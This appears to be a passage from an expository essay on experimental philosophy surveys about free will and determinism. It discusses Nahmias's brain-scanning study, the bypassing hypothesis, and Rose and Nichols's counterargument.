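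Participants were more willing to say that people were free and responsible when the causes were thoughts, desires and plans. Both versions are equally deterministic, so someone who thinks determinism rules out free will should give the same answer to both.

Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter (2014) asked people about an extreme case of predicting decisions from brain activity. In their story, a woman called Jill wears a brain-scanning cap for a month, and neuroscientists use it to correctly predict every decision she makes, including how she will vote, before she is aware of deciding. In an article for *Scientific American* the following year, Nahmias reported that more than 80% of participants thought such technology was possible, yet 87% said that Jill still had free will. About three-quarters denied that the technology would show that people lack free will.

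In another version, the scientists could also use the cap to change Jill's decisions. Participants were then much less willing to say she acted freely. Jill in this version is like Caruso's Elizabeth, whose desires came from neuroscientists. Interference seems to have affected participants' judgments much more than prediction did.

Nahmias explains why neurons worry people in one experiment and not in another by what he calls bypassing. People think someone's decisions are bypassed when they think that what she wants, believes and decides makes no difference to what she does. Determinism does not imply bypassing, since the past may determine what a person does through what she wants. But people who read that neurons cause everything may picture the neurons producing a person's actions without involving her wishes, much as Yudkowsky thought people picture physics as a rival to themselves.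 Jill's story is less likely to suggest this, because the cap predicts her actions by reading her decisions.

To test the explanation, Nahmias and Dylan Murray used a pair of imaginary universes from an earlier study by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe. In Universe A, past events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. In Universe B, they completely cause everything except human decisions. When Nichols and Knobe asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully responsible for what they did, 86% of participants said no. But when they described a man in Universe A who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children, 72% said he was fully responsible.

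Nahmias and Murray added questions about bypassing, such as whether people's decisions in Universe A have any effect on what they do. Most participants who denied that people there were free and responsible also said that those people's decisions had no effect. Nahmias and Murray concluded that these participants had misread determinism as the claim that deciding is useless, and were not really objecting to determinism itself.

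David Rose and Nichols (2013) thought that the explanation had cause and effect reversed. A link between two answers doesn't show which one led to the other, so they compared statistical models of how the answers might depend on one another. In the model that fit best, people first judge that nobody in Universe A is free and then conclude that decisions there do nothing. On their reading, the participants understood the story and thought that nobody really *decides* where everything is fixed in advance, so there are no decisions to have any effect.

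The statistics alone can't settle this, since the same answers may fit more than one order of reasoning. It would help to remind participants that the people in Universe A weigh their options and would have acted differently if they had wanted something else, and then see what they say. If they then call these people free, they had probably misread the story. If they still say that nobody decides anything, Rose and Nichols are probably right.

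The dispute matters because the two readings give the survey answers different weight. Someone who thinks that the woman's neurons bypass her wish for tea has made a mistake about her, and that mistake doesn't make her authorship any more doubtful. Whether her wish makes a difference to her reach is a question for neuroscientists and for philosophers who study causes, and a survey can't answer it. If people understand the story and still deny that she decides, their answers show that, as they use the word "decide", a decision must not be settled in advance.

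That would be a difficulty for a compatibilist who claims to describe what everyone already means, but it wouldn't show that the woman lacks anything she was supposed to have. People once thought that a solid table had no gaps, and when physicists found that it was mostly empty space, most of us went on calling it solid.
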